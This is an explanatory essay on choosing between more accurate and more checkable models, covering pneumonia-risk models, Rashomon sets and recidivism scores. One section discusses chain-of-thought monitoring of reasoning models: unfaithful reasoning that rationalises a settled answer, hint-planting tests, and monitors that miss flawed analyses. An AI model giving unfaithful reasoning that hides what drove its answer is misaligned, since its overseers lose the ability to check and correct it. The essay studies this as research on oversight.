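# Trading accuracy for monitorability when choosing AI models for high-stakes decisions

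## Choosing between a more accurate model and one that can be checked

Hospitals, banks and other organisations use statistical and machine-learning models to help decide whom to admit, whom to lend to and which cases need a second look. A model's deployer is the organisation that chooses it, uses it and is responsible for the results. Sometimes a deployer must choose between a model that makes fewer errors on past cases and one that makes more but lets a person check how it arrives at its answers. Researchers usually call this the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The trade-off does not always exist, but where it does, a deployer can measure how much accuracy would be lost and weigh that against the value of being able to check the model. Developers of large language models now face a similar choice, because some of these models write out their reasoning before they answer,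 and keeping that reasoning readable can require more computation or reduce capability.

### The pneumonia models

The standard example is a large US research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit the high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recounted it two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Rich Caruana had worked on the original models, so this is a participant's account.

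The project had two datasets. On one, the best model was a neural network with an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up a weight for each patient characteristic. (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On the other dataset, the network led by about 0.02. The team still decided against using it on patients because of a rule found by a different model, which learned if-then rules that anyone could read. The rule assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma.

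The rule described the records correctly, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model had therefore learned the combined effect of asthma and intensive care. The predictions were meant to help decide which patients to admit to hospital. Used for that decision, the rule would have kept asthmatic patients at home, without the intensive care that explained their low death rate.

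*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) had already stated the assumption that let this happen. All 14,199 patients in the study were inpatients, so the researchers had to assume that someone with a very low chance of dying in hospital would also have a very low chance of dying at home. That assumption is false for asthmatics. Getting better data would have required randomly assigning sick people to hospital or home, which the researchers ruled out as unethical.

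Caruana and colleagues could have repaired the neural network's asthma problem, for example by retraining without the asthmatic patients or removing the asthma variable. They rejected the network because they worried about what else it had learned. If the rule model had found the asthma pattern, the network surely had too, and since it was more accurate, it might have found others that the rules missed. In Caruana's hypothetical example, if doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned to recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but a person could find the weight responsible and change it.

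Later work supports the worry. For the 2015 paper Caruana and colleagues went back to the larger dataset with a newer kind of model, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where each fⱼ is a curve for one variable, each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of variables, and g converts a probability into log odds so that the contributions simply add up. A doctor can look at every curve. The model reached an AUC of 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression on the same patients, which closes most of the roughly 0.02 by which the neural network had led. It showed the asthma effect again. It also showed that a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease each appeared to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference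 abstract, the 1990s rule model had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody noticed those patterns at the time, though the network had probably learned them. That vindicates the team's caution. It also counts somewhat against readable models, since reading the rules had revealed only one of the traps in the data.

The gap between 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression overstates how much accuracy was at stake. Those figures match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), where the network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. In the same comparison, a readable set of 35 rules scored 0.851, and the difference from the network was not statistically significant. Logistic regression had scored 0.829 when trained on half as many patients, and the researchers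 suspected that their way of selecting variables had hurt it on the full set. Choosing a readable model on those data would therefore have lowered the score by about 0.01 rather than 0.09, and with only 686 test patients, the true difference could have been zero. Research on Rashomon sets, the sets of models whose error is within a small tolerance of the best one's, examines near-ties like this.

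Still, 0.01 may be worth a lot. The 2005 study reached the opposite conclusion from Caruana's and argued for the most accurate models obtainable. It estimated that each one-point drop in the percentage of emergency pneumonia patients admitted would save the United States about $89 million a year in 1994 dollars.

### Counting errors

The 2005 study also illustrates the error terms that any such comparison needs. The researchers picked a cut-off for the network's risk score and supposed that patients above it would go to hospital and those below it would go home. A "dire outcome" means death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory or circulatory failure.

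| | Dire outcome | No dire outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network recommends hospital | 74 true positives | 218 false positives | 292 |
| Network recommends home | 5 false negatives | 389 true negatives | 394 |
| Total | 79 | 607 | 686 |

Here, a false positive is a patient admitted unnecessarily, and a false negative is a patient sent home who then gets much worse. The model flagged 74 of the 79 patients who had dire outcomes, a true positive rate of 94 per cent. It did not flag 389 of the other 607 patients, a true negative rate of 64 per cent.

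The model's accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all cases it gets right, is 67 per cent. Sending everyone home would score 88 per cent but miss all 79 dire outcomes. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, found the same problem in real rule sets on the larger dataset. Their most accurate rule set was right 89.9 per cent of the time, but it labelled as low risk 422 of the 451 test patients who died. Another was right only 44.6 per cent of the time, but it labelled 15 of them as low risk. The clinicians wanted something like this second rule set, because 99 per cent of the patients it labelled as low risk survived. A loss of accuracy therefore means little until someone has specified which errors matter and how much.

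AUC does not require a cut-off. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with a dire outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. In a well-calibrated model, about one in ten patients given a 10 per cent risk have the outcome. Halving every predicted risk in such a model would leave the AUC unchanged, but the predictions would then be half the true rates. The winning pneumonia network was trained to rank patients rather than to estimate their risks, so its high AUC gave no assurance that a doctor could read its outputs as probabilities.

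AUC also counts performance at cut-offs that no hospital would use. The 1997 study looked at usable ones instead. It asked each of eight models to pick out the safest 10 to 60 per cent of patients and counted how many of those died. The error rates of all eight lay within one percentage point of each other, and the researchers calculated that telling any of the others apart from logistic regression would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients. (A percentage point is not trivial here. When the models picked out the safest 30 per cent, they were all wrong less than 1.5 per cent of the time.)

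None of these measures would have caught the asthma error. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and their asthmatics had also gone to intensive care, so a model scored better if it ranked asthmatics as low risk. Correcting the asthma weight would probably have lowered the measured AUC while making the model safer to use. Part of an opaque model's measured advantage can therefore come from patterns that a deployer would want to remove.

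### Three things a deployer might check

"A model that can be checked" covers at least three different arrangements, and they give a deployer different things.

The first is a transparent model, one whose whole decision rule a person can read, such as a short scoring table or a small decision tree. That rule produces every answer the model gives, for future patients as well as past ones, and a doctor can review it before anyone's treatment depends on it. The rule can still be wrong. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading even their own curves as causal, since adding or removing a correlated variable and retraining would change them. Readers may also fail to understand the rule, although oddities tend to stand out. The curve for heart rate had such a strange shape that the researchers went back to the data and found that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, because whoever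 compiled the records had entered every normal value as zero.

Transparent models also become harder to check as they grow. The same paper describes a model of hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms. That is too many curves for a person to review, so the researchers showed only the few terms that contributed most to each patient's score. A person using this method is checking individual predictions, and could miss a bad term that wasn't among the main contributors for any patient they looked at.

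The second arrangement keeps an opaque model, one whose decision rule is too complex for a person to follow, and adds an explanation afterwards. Some tools estimate how much each input contributed to one prediction. Others fit a simple model that imitates the opaque one, at least for similar cases. Such an explanation can point a doctor to something worth looking at, but it is separate from the model, so unlike a transparent model's rule, it isn't guaranteed to show how the decision was made. If a simple imitation agreed with the opaque model on every case, the deployer could use the imitation instead, but if they disagree on some cases, those may include the asthmatics. Explanations written for users have a further weakness. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that they may be optimised for clarity,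 compliance with policy or persuasion.

The third is a chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model (a language model trained to reason at length before it answers) writes while working towards its answer. This text is closer to the process that produces the answer than an explanation added later, because the model can use it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed number of layers for each word they produce. A long series of dependent steps does not fit into one pass, so the model has to write intermediate results into the text, where later passes can use them. On hard enough problems, some of the reasoning therefore has to appear in the chain of thought. People can read it by default, since the models learned from human language.

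Korbak and colleagues name several gaps in that argument. Some relevant reasoning may never appear in the text, a model could in principle come to use words in ways that people cannot decode, and on easy problems a model does not need to write out its reasoning at all. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) replicates work by Emmons and colleagues, who distinguish a chain of thought that does the computation from one that rationalises an answer the model has already settled on. This distinction matters a good deal for hospitals and banks. A large model may be able to estimate a patient's risk from a page of test results in a single pass, in which case the reasoning it then writes could have played no part in the estimate.

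A chain of thought covers only one case. Reading the chains of thought for a hundred patients does not show what the model will do with the next patient, whereas a scoring table does. Some providers release only a summary, so deployers may not see the original text. Later models could also lack readable reasoning, since the UK AI Security Institute lists text-based reasoning among the properties of today's systems that may not last.

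### Faithfulness and monitorability

People who ask whether they can trust a chain of thought may be asking about its faithfulness or its monitorability. Faithfulness is how closely the stated reasoning matches what actually produced the answer. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can determine a specified property of the model's behaviour from what the monitor is allowed to see. A monitor is a person or AI system that reads a model's outputs or reasoning and flags problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stresses that monitorability depends on both the model and the monitor, because a more capable monitor can get more out of the same text.

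Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so researchers test it indirectly. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), for example, tests whether reading a model's chain of thought helps a second model predict how the first would answer a slightly altered question. It should help if the stated reasons are the real ones. To measure monitorability, researchers make a change that sways the model's answer, such as planting a hint, and check whether a monitor can detect the influence from the chain of thought. The usual score, g-mean², is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate.

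An explanation can be useful to a monitor without being very faithful to how the model got its answer, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model's explanation says that asthma lowers a patient's risk, but the model didn't use that claim to get the number it gives. The explanation is unfaithful, but a doctor who reads it will still catch the mistake. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) makes the same point in general terms. An explanation can also be faithful but too technical for the monitor to judge.

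Li and colleagues tested whether a model's stated reasoning is connected to its answer and whether a monitor can use that reasoning to judge the answer. In one study, they had DeepSeek-14B, an openly available reasoning model, analyse computer code for security flaws. They located a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied its statements that it had found a flaw. Removing the pattern changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random patterns, which is modest evidence that the stated reasoning was connected to the answer. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer, but it got only 42 per cent of the grades right. Marking every analysis "correct" would have got 53 per cent. Across three reasoning models, the jury rejected only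 4 of 34 wrong analyses. Two human graders working from the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the material contained enough information to grade the analyses, and the jury seems to have had trouble telling sound arguments from plausible ones.

In the other study, the researchers falsely told the model that an expert favoured a wrong answer to a factual question. A monitor correctly sorted all 22 test cases into swayed and unswayed, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, because swayed answers were wrong and unswayed ones were right. Seven attempts to find where in the model the false claim took effect failed, so it remains unclear whether the reasoning was faithful. Both studies are small, and stronger monitors might do better on the code, but the results are enough to show that a deployer with evidence of one property should not assume the other.

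For most deployers, monitorability is more useful than faithfulness because they want to catch errors before they do harm. Faithfulness matters more when the deployer owes someone a true account of why a decision was made. Deployers can't safely assume either. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds unfaithful reasoning even among the most advanced public models, although internal evaluations show less of it in more powerful models.

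### What accuracy loss, for whom, and compared with what

The pneumonia team gave up some measured accuracy for a model they could read and correct. Whether that was the right choice depends partly on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in a talk on the same kind of model, says the uncorrected version is right for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they actually get, so the low risk estimate is accurate for that purpose. Only a doctor deciding on treatment needs the correction. The choice also affects patients within the hospital differently, since a more accurate network might help the average patient a little but harm a few asthmatics a great deal.

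The choice also depends on what else the team could have done. The 1997 study proposed a trial in which randomly chosen doctors would have the model's advice and others would not. If the first group treated more patients at home and their patients did at least as well, the trial would have shown that the model was useful without anyone having to read it. Such a trial tests what a hospital cares about, but patients bear the risk while it runs, and a good average can hide harm to a small group. Doctors are also a check, since many would presumably have refused to send an asthmatic with pneumonia home, whatever the network recommended. The more reliably they would have refused, the less the hospital gained by reading the model's rules.

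Language models raise the same issues, and a developer may accept extra computation or lost capability to keep a model's reasoning monitorable. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax". Korbak and colleagues suggest that a developer whose model becomes harder to monitor during training might go back to an earlier version. They also think a developer could reasonably accept slightly worse monitorability for a dramatic improvement in the model's behaviour.

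A deployer then has to decide how many more errors, weighted by the harm they do to the people affected, to accept from a model that a particular person or system can check. The alternative is the more accurate model with the best other safeguards available. Sometimes the deployer should accept no extra errors, because the checkable model is just as accurate or because nobody will check it.

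## Why many different models can be almost equally accurate

In the 2005 pneumonia study, a neural network and a set of 35 readable rules ranked patients almost equally well, although their formulas had very little in common. The statistician Leo Breiman had described this pattern in 2001. Rudin (2025) recounts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman noticed many different equations often reach about the same minimum error rate on one dataset. He named this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of a crime.

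Breiman used the effect to criticise statisticians who inferred causes from a fitted model, since two models could fit the same data equally well but imply different causes. Yet Breiman believed that accurate prediction generally required complex models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that these two views conflict, because if a dataset has many good models, some of them are probably simple, and a deployer can then have both accuracy and transparency. Rudin suggests that Breiman missed this because the simple models of the time were weak. They were mostly straight-line formulas, or decision trees that an algorithm built one question at a time without revisiting earlier choices. Most of the theory on this question comes from Rudin's research group, which advocates transparent models for high-stakes decisions.

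### The Rashomon set

Formally, the Rashomon set of near-best models is

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here F is the class (for example, all decision trees up to a certain depth), L(f) is the loss of model f, f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and ε is the tolerance. The loss can be any measure of how bad the predictions are. The simplest is the error rate, the share of cases a model gets wrong. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, study the Rashomon ratio, the share of the class that belongs to the set:

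ratio = |R(ε)| / |F|

For models with continuous weights, volumes replace the counts.

Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loans and six candidate rules for predicting which borrowers will default.

| Rule | Errors | ε = 0.005 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with 40 variables | 270 | in | in | in |
| Points table with four items | 276 | out | in | in |
| Tree with two questions | 278 | out | in | in |
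| Default if debt exceeds half the credit limit | 285 | out | out | in |
| Default if the borrower missed a payment last year | 301 | out | out | out |
| Nobody defaults | 480 | out | out | out |

The network makes the fewest errors. At ε = 0.01 the bank allows ten more errors per 1,000 loans, so the set includes every rule with at most 280 errors. Three of the six rules qualify, which makes the ratio 3/6. Two of those three are transparent, and the better one makes six more errors per 1,000 loans than the network. At ε = 0.005 the bank allows only five more, so neither transparent rule qualifies.

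The class of models matters as much as the tolerance. If the bank adds 94 useless rules to its list, the ratio at ε = 0.01 drops to 3/100, although the bank has the same three good options. If it removes the neural network instead, the points table becomes the best model and the limit rises to 286 errors. The single question about debt then falls within the limit, even though it makes 15 more errors than the network. A deployer who wants to know how much accuracy they would give up for transparency should therefore measure the tolerance from the best model of any kind.

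All of these counts come from past loans. The true Rashomon set uses error rates on future cases, so nobody can observe it directly.

### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr start with a complex class of models, F₂, and a simpler class inside it, F₁. F₂ might contain boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, while F₁ contains only single trees. They want to know whether F₁ contains a model about as accurate as the best in F₂ before anyone searches for one. The search can take a lot of computing time because no known method finds the best small tree or points table quickly in every case.

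Suppose that at least one simple model really is within γ of the best complex model on future cases. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, the simple model that does best on the training data has a training loss of at most

L(f₂*) + γ + b√(ln(1/p) / 2n)

where L(f₂*) is the best complex model's loss on future cases, b is the largest possible loss on one case, and n is the number of training cases. With error rate as the loss, 10,000 cases and p = 0.01, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. Since F₁ is small, its training results also carry over fairly well to new cases. So the deployer can search the simple class alone and lose little. The weak point is the opening supposition, which concerns future cases and which nobody can check.

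To estimate how often the bound holds, the researchers imagine drawing the simple models at random from the complex class. If a share r of the complex class is good, the chance that none of the simple models is good is about (1 − r) raised to the power |F₁|, the number of simple models. With 100,000 simple models, the bound holds with 99 per cent probability if r is just 0.0053 per cent, or one good model in about 19,000. With 1,000 simple models, r has to be 0.53 per cent.

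The researchers acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, so they also prove a version with more realistic assumptions. They assume that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it, where distance measures how much two models' outputs differ overall. They also assume that two models a distance δ apart differ in loss by at most K × δ, for some constant K. Suppose each model is a point, and we fit as many separate balls of radius δ as possible inside the Rashomon set. Each ball contains a simple model, so the set has at least as many simple models as balls.

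The argument needs both assumptions, as Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) illustrate in an earlier version, *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*. If the simple models are all close together in one part of the class, the set of good models can be large and contain none of them. If the loss changes abruptly between similar models, a simple model can be very similar to a good one and still be bad. Error rates change abruptly because a tiny change in a borrower's score can move it across the cut-off.

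The result depends mainly on the assumption about distance. The best complex model is itself in the set, so it has a simple neighbour whose loss is at most K × δ higher. At least one fairly accurate simple model therefore exists, however small the set is. A larger set contains more of them, which helps a deployer who also wants the model to be fair or to use only certain variables. The usefulness of the result depends on how small δ can get while the simple models stay readable. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, consider the assumption reasonable, since shallow trees approximate deeper ones and any boosted model is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But a tree that closely matches a boosted model may be far too big for a person to read.

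The ratios in real data are also far smaller than those in the random-draw calculation. Semenova, Rudin and Parr ran five standard algorithms on 38 datasets and estimated each dataset's ratio by sampling trees of depth seven, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The "large" ratios were around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, more than 30 orders of magnitude below 0.0053 per cent. At that ratio, 100,000 randomly drawn models would almost certainly all be bad. Yet on the datasets with the largest ratios, logistic regression and single trees scored within about five points of the more complex methods. Simple models evidently do much better than random draws, but the evidence for this comes from the experiments, and five points is a wide margin for a bank or hospital that cares about a one-point difference.

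The researchers suggest an easy test based on these results. A deployer runs several different algorithms, and if they all do about equally well on new cases, a search for a simple model is probably worthwhile. Similar scores do not prove that the set is large. On a dataset of handwritten 4s and 9s, all five algorithms did well even though the ratio was too small to measure. But if one of the accurate models is a short logistic regression, the deployer already has a simple model and may not care how large the set is.

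### Why noisy outcomes help

Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events after the bank decides, such as losing a job. Later events also affect whether a patient falls ill within a year or a released prisoner commits another crime. Researchers call this randomness "noise", and it narrows the gap in accuracy between good and mediocre models.

Suppose each recorded outcome flips with probability ρ. A model with error rate e then has error rate e(1 − 2ρ) + ρ. At ρ = 0.2, error rates of 10 and 14 per cent become 26 and 28.4 per cent. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4, so a tolerance of three points now admits both models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr prove that random flips of this kind never shrink the true set.

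Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route that goes through the analyst's own choices:

1. Noise makes the loss vary more from case to case. For a model with error rate e the variance is e(1 − e), which in the example rises from 0.09 to 0.19 for the better model.
2. With more variance, performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases.
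3. The analyst tests the models on held-out cases, sees that the complex ones have overfitted, and switches to a simpler class, for example by limiting the depth of the trees.
4. In the simpler class, good models make up a larger share of the total, because each extra level of depth adds bad trees much faster than good ones.

They proved the last step for decision trees under assumptions about the features and leaves, and observed the same pattern across 19 datasets. They also added noise to 12 datasets by flipping up to a quarter of the outcomes, and the number of trees in the set rose on average as the noise increased. They acknowledge that the link between noise and larger sets rests mostly on experiments, and that it may not hold for losses that let one badly misclassified case dominate.

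The third step probably matters most to a deployer. If complex models overfit, a simpler class does better on new cases, whatever the ratio. But that class may only be simpler than the analyst's starting point. In one of the experiments, noise led to boosted models with fewer trees, and a boosted model with 50 trees instead of 500 is still opaque.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues conclude that in lending, health care and criminal justice, people are wrong to presume that opaque models are more accurate. This seems fair as a default expectation, but the difference in accuracy between two models depends on the kind of noise. If repayment is partly random, no model can predict the random part, and the smaller gap is the real one. If clerks recorded some outcomes wrongly, the two models in the example still differ by four points on what actually happened to people, and choosing the worse one loses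 more accuracy than the records show.

Some datasets without noise also have large sets of almost equally accurate models, so noise is not the only cause. The set is tiny when a complicated function determines the outcome exactly. According to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, this is why a simple model trained to imitate an opaque one usually loses accuracy. The opaque model's answers contain no noise, so the simple model has to reproduce a complicated function exactly. A transparent model trained on the real outcomes only has to predict them as well as the opaque model does.

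### Ties that more data would break

Parikh's *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) sorts the causes of these ties by what would remove them. Some ties exist because there are too few cases. In the 2005 pneumonia study, a larger sample might have shown a difference in accuracy between the network and the 35 rules. As a hospital collects more cases, a transparent model will stay in the set if its true error rate is within ε of the best model's, and drop out if it only looked that good. A tie on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that choosing a transparent model sacrifices no accuracy.

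Models can also be equally accurate because the records omit relevant information. Suppose that in one pneumonia model, asthma itself protects patients, while in another, intensive care protects them. If the data do not include treatment, both models can fit equally well, and even a million more records of the same kind would not distinguish them. The hospital would need different data, such as a record of who received intensive care or the results of an experiment. Parikh's remaining causes are the analyst's choices, such as the random starting point of training or a cap on the number of variables.

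### Finding the set in practice

Even for small trees, a computer cannot test every candidate. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) note in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that 20 yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) were the first to list the whole set for sparse trees, meaning trees with few leaves, in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. Their algorithm, TreeFARMS, scores each tree by its error rate plus a penalty for every leaf. It finds the best score, sets a limit slightly above it, and then builds trees piece by piece. It scores each unfinished tree as if the unfinished part will make as few errors as possible. If that score still exceeds the limit, no completed version of the tree can belong to the set, so the algorithm discards them all at once. For instance, if the bank's limit is 280 errors, the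 algorithm discards a half-built tree that has already made 281, along with every tree that begins that way.

The list can still be enormous. For COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, Xin and colleagues found 10¹² trees with scores within 15 per cent of the best. That is too many to store, so they provide a way to sample them. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents an exact method that is up to 100 times faster and lists trees from best to worst, so the user can stop at any point. Exact methods still slow down exponentially as trees get deeper or the number of features grows. Heile and colleagues' algorithm, PRAXIS, saves time by completing each unfinished tree with a quick, fairly good guess and dropping it if the resulting score is over the limit. It can miss trees that belong in the set, but in tests it usually found almost all of them.

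Additive models, which sum one curve per variable, have continuous weights, so the almost equally accurate ones cannot be listed one by one. Researchers instead approximate the set of these models by sampling weights from a region around the best ones. Listing every almost equally accurate neural network is also infeasible, according to *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026). Researchers retrain the network many times, or randomly switch off parts of it, to get versions that are likely to be about as accurate. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026) presents a sampler for any kind of model. It found at least as wide a range of explanations as exhaustive methods such as TreeFARMS, with up to about 100 times fewer models.

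A deployer who wants a transparent model can take the best opaque model's error rate, add ε, and search only a transparent class for models below that limit. If an exact search of all trees up to depth four finds nothing, no such tree meets that limit on those data, although a points table might. A quick search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that no such tree exists. Xin and colleagues found that the tree-growing algorithm CART rarely produced a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different subsets of the data. A deployer who tries one CART tree and finds it much less accurate than the opaque model may therefore have used a poor algorithm.

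The number of models in the set doesn't reliably show how much choice there is. A tree that checks missed payments and then debt can give every borrower the same result as one that checks them in the opposite order, and *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) found many such duplicates in real sets. The number also depends heavily on the class of model. In *Falling Trees* (2026), the set for a reoffending dataset had about 4,142 ordinary sparse trees but only about 16 of a more restricted kind designed for ranking risks. The restriction barely raised the test loss there, from 0.305 to 0.308. On a dataset of car evaluations, which had two ordinary trees and one restricted tree, it raised the loss from 0.141 to 0.242. These two results fit the theory about noise, but the loss also rose on the Adult income data, from 0.240 to 0.293, although outcomes there are presumably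 noisy as well.

### Different decisions for the same person

The bank's points table and two-question tree make 276 and 278 errors, but they can still disagree about many borrowers. If both are wrong about the same 200, the points table alone is wrong about another 76 and the tree alone about another 78. They then give different answers for 154 of the 1,000 borrowers, and what happens to those people depends on which rule the bank chooses.

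Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and often measure it by ambiguity, the share of cases for which models in the set give conflicting predictions. Parikh cites a 2020 study by Marx and colleagues in which the choice of model changed the classification of more than 10 per cent of people. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites later research showing that models disagree most about people near the cut-off, and that the disagreement disproportionately affects minority groups.

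*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) shows why predictions for people near the cut-off are the most likely to differ between models of similar accuracy. If a borrower's true chance of default is p, reversing the best prediction for that borrower adds |2p − 1| expected errors. This adds 0.1 expected errors for a borrower with a 55 per cent chance of default and 0.9 for one with a 95 per cent chance. With 1,000 borrowers and ε = 0.01, a model can add up to ten expected errors and stay in the set. It could therefore reverse the predictions for 100 borrowers at 55 per cent, but for only 11 at 95 per cent.

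Dai and colleagues also show that the set grows very quickly with ε, and that in large datasets the average member's loss of accuracy is close to the full ε, since there are far more ways to make ten extra errors than one. They count every possible combination of answers as a model, including many that no training method would produce, so real sets may behave differently. Still, a deployer that sets ε at two percentage points and chooses for readability alone should be prepared to lose the full two points.

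Models can also give the same answer but base it on different information. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this decision-basis multiplicity. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues give a related example from a dataset released by the credit-scoring company FICO, on which boosted trees and logistic regression were about equally accurate. Scrambling an outside estimate of each applicant's risk raised the boosted trees' loss by 18 per cent and the logistic regression's by 2 per cent. Scrambling a measure of how much revolving credit applicants were using raised the boosted trees' loss by 3 per cent and the logistic regression's by 23 per cent. A bank that has to tell applicants why it turned them down might therefore give different reasons depending on which of these models it chose.

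A transparent model lets the bank see which question decided a case and debate whether it should have, but it does not remove this arbitrariness. The bank can also estimate how many people the choice of model affects without listing every model in the set. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that a small, varied collection of models gave nearly the same ambiguity as about two million trees. The collection should include models trained on slightly different records because, as *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes, changes in the training data or procedure can also change individual predictions.

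### Language models

These theorems concern classifiers and, in a few cases, simple regressions, trained on a fixed set of cases with recorded outcomes. They apply to the reasoning of language models only by analogy. A language model with a readable chain of thought is not a simple model, since it can have as many weights as one whose reasoning nobody can follow. None of the theorems shows that every capable language model has a readable one close to it, as deep trees have shallow ones. Rudin also counts language among the problems with little noise, where very complex networks dominate, so the argument from noise helps little here.

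Neural networks with similar scores can behave quite differently on unfamiliar cases, sometimes even when only the random seed differs. By analogy, some ways of training a language model might keep its reasoning readable with little loss of capability, but this has to be tested on language models.

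## How much accuracy transparent models give up in practice

On tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of missed payments, the best transparent models usually score within about 0.01 AUC of boosted trees. But these models are often too big to read comfortably, and smaller ones lose more accuracy. The older comparisons also predate a newer kind of opaque model that now beats boosted trees on many datasets.

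### Rudin's case from recidivism data

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the best-known case against opaque models, Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, where simple models and neural networks often perform about equally well once the data is carefully prepared. Rudin had worked on problems in health care, criminal justice, energy and credit without finding one that needed a fully opaque model.

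The main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin compares it with three rules found by the CORELS algorithm, which predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. Like the tree-search algorithm TreeFARMS, CORELS minimises the error rate plus a penalty for size, and it proves that no other list built from the same conditions does better on that measure. With a penalty of 0.005 per rule, a rule is kept only if it reduces the error rate by at least half a percentage point. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) tested such lists on 6,907 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time and COMPAS 66.0 per cent, and both figures varied by nearly two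 points between test sets. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 54 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that a court gains no accuracy by paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about opaque models in general. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin notes that its designers did not use any standard machine-learning algorithm. The rules therefore matched a commercial product that may not have been the most accurate model available. Rudin's point about data entry applies more widely. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant, so if clerks get 1 per cent of them wrong, about 73 per cent of defendants are scored on at least one wrong fact. A test on clean records would not measure the resulting loss of accuracy.

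*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) is a better test, because it compares transparent models with machine-learning methods such as boosted trees. The researchers predicted six types of reoffending over six months and over two years. On about 250,000 records from Kentucky, boosted trees were the best opaque model on every task, and the best transparent model's AUC differed from theirs by 0.004 to 0.015. On only 1,954 records from Broward County, the differences ranged from 0.002 to 0.026. The best opaque model there was sometimes logistic regression, which the researchers counted as opaque because it can have too many terms to read.

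Accuracy also depended on the type of transparent model. Additive models did well in both places. The short scoring tables did worse than the other transparent models in Kentucky, where one table gave a point each for having at least two, three and five prior arrests. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) found that no model was best on all three criteria on parole data from Georgia.

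### Large additive models and short ones

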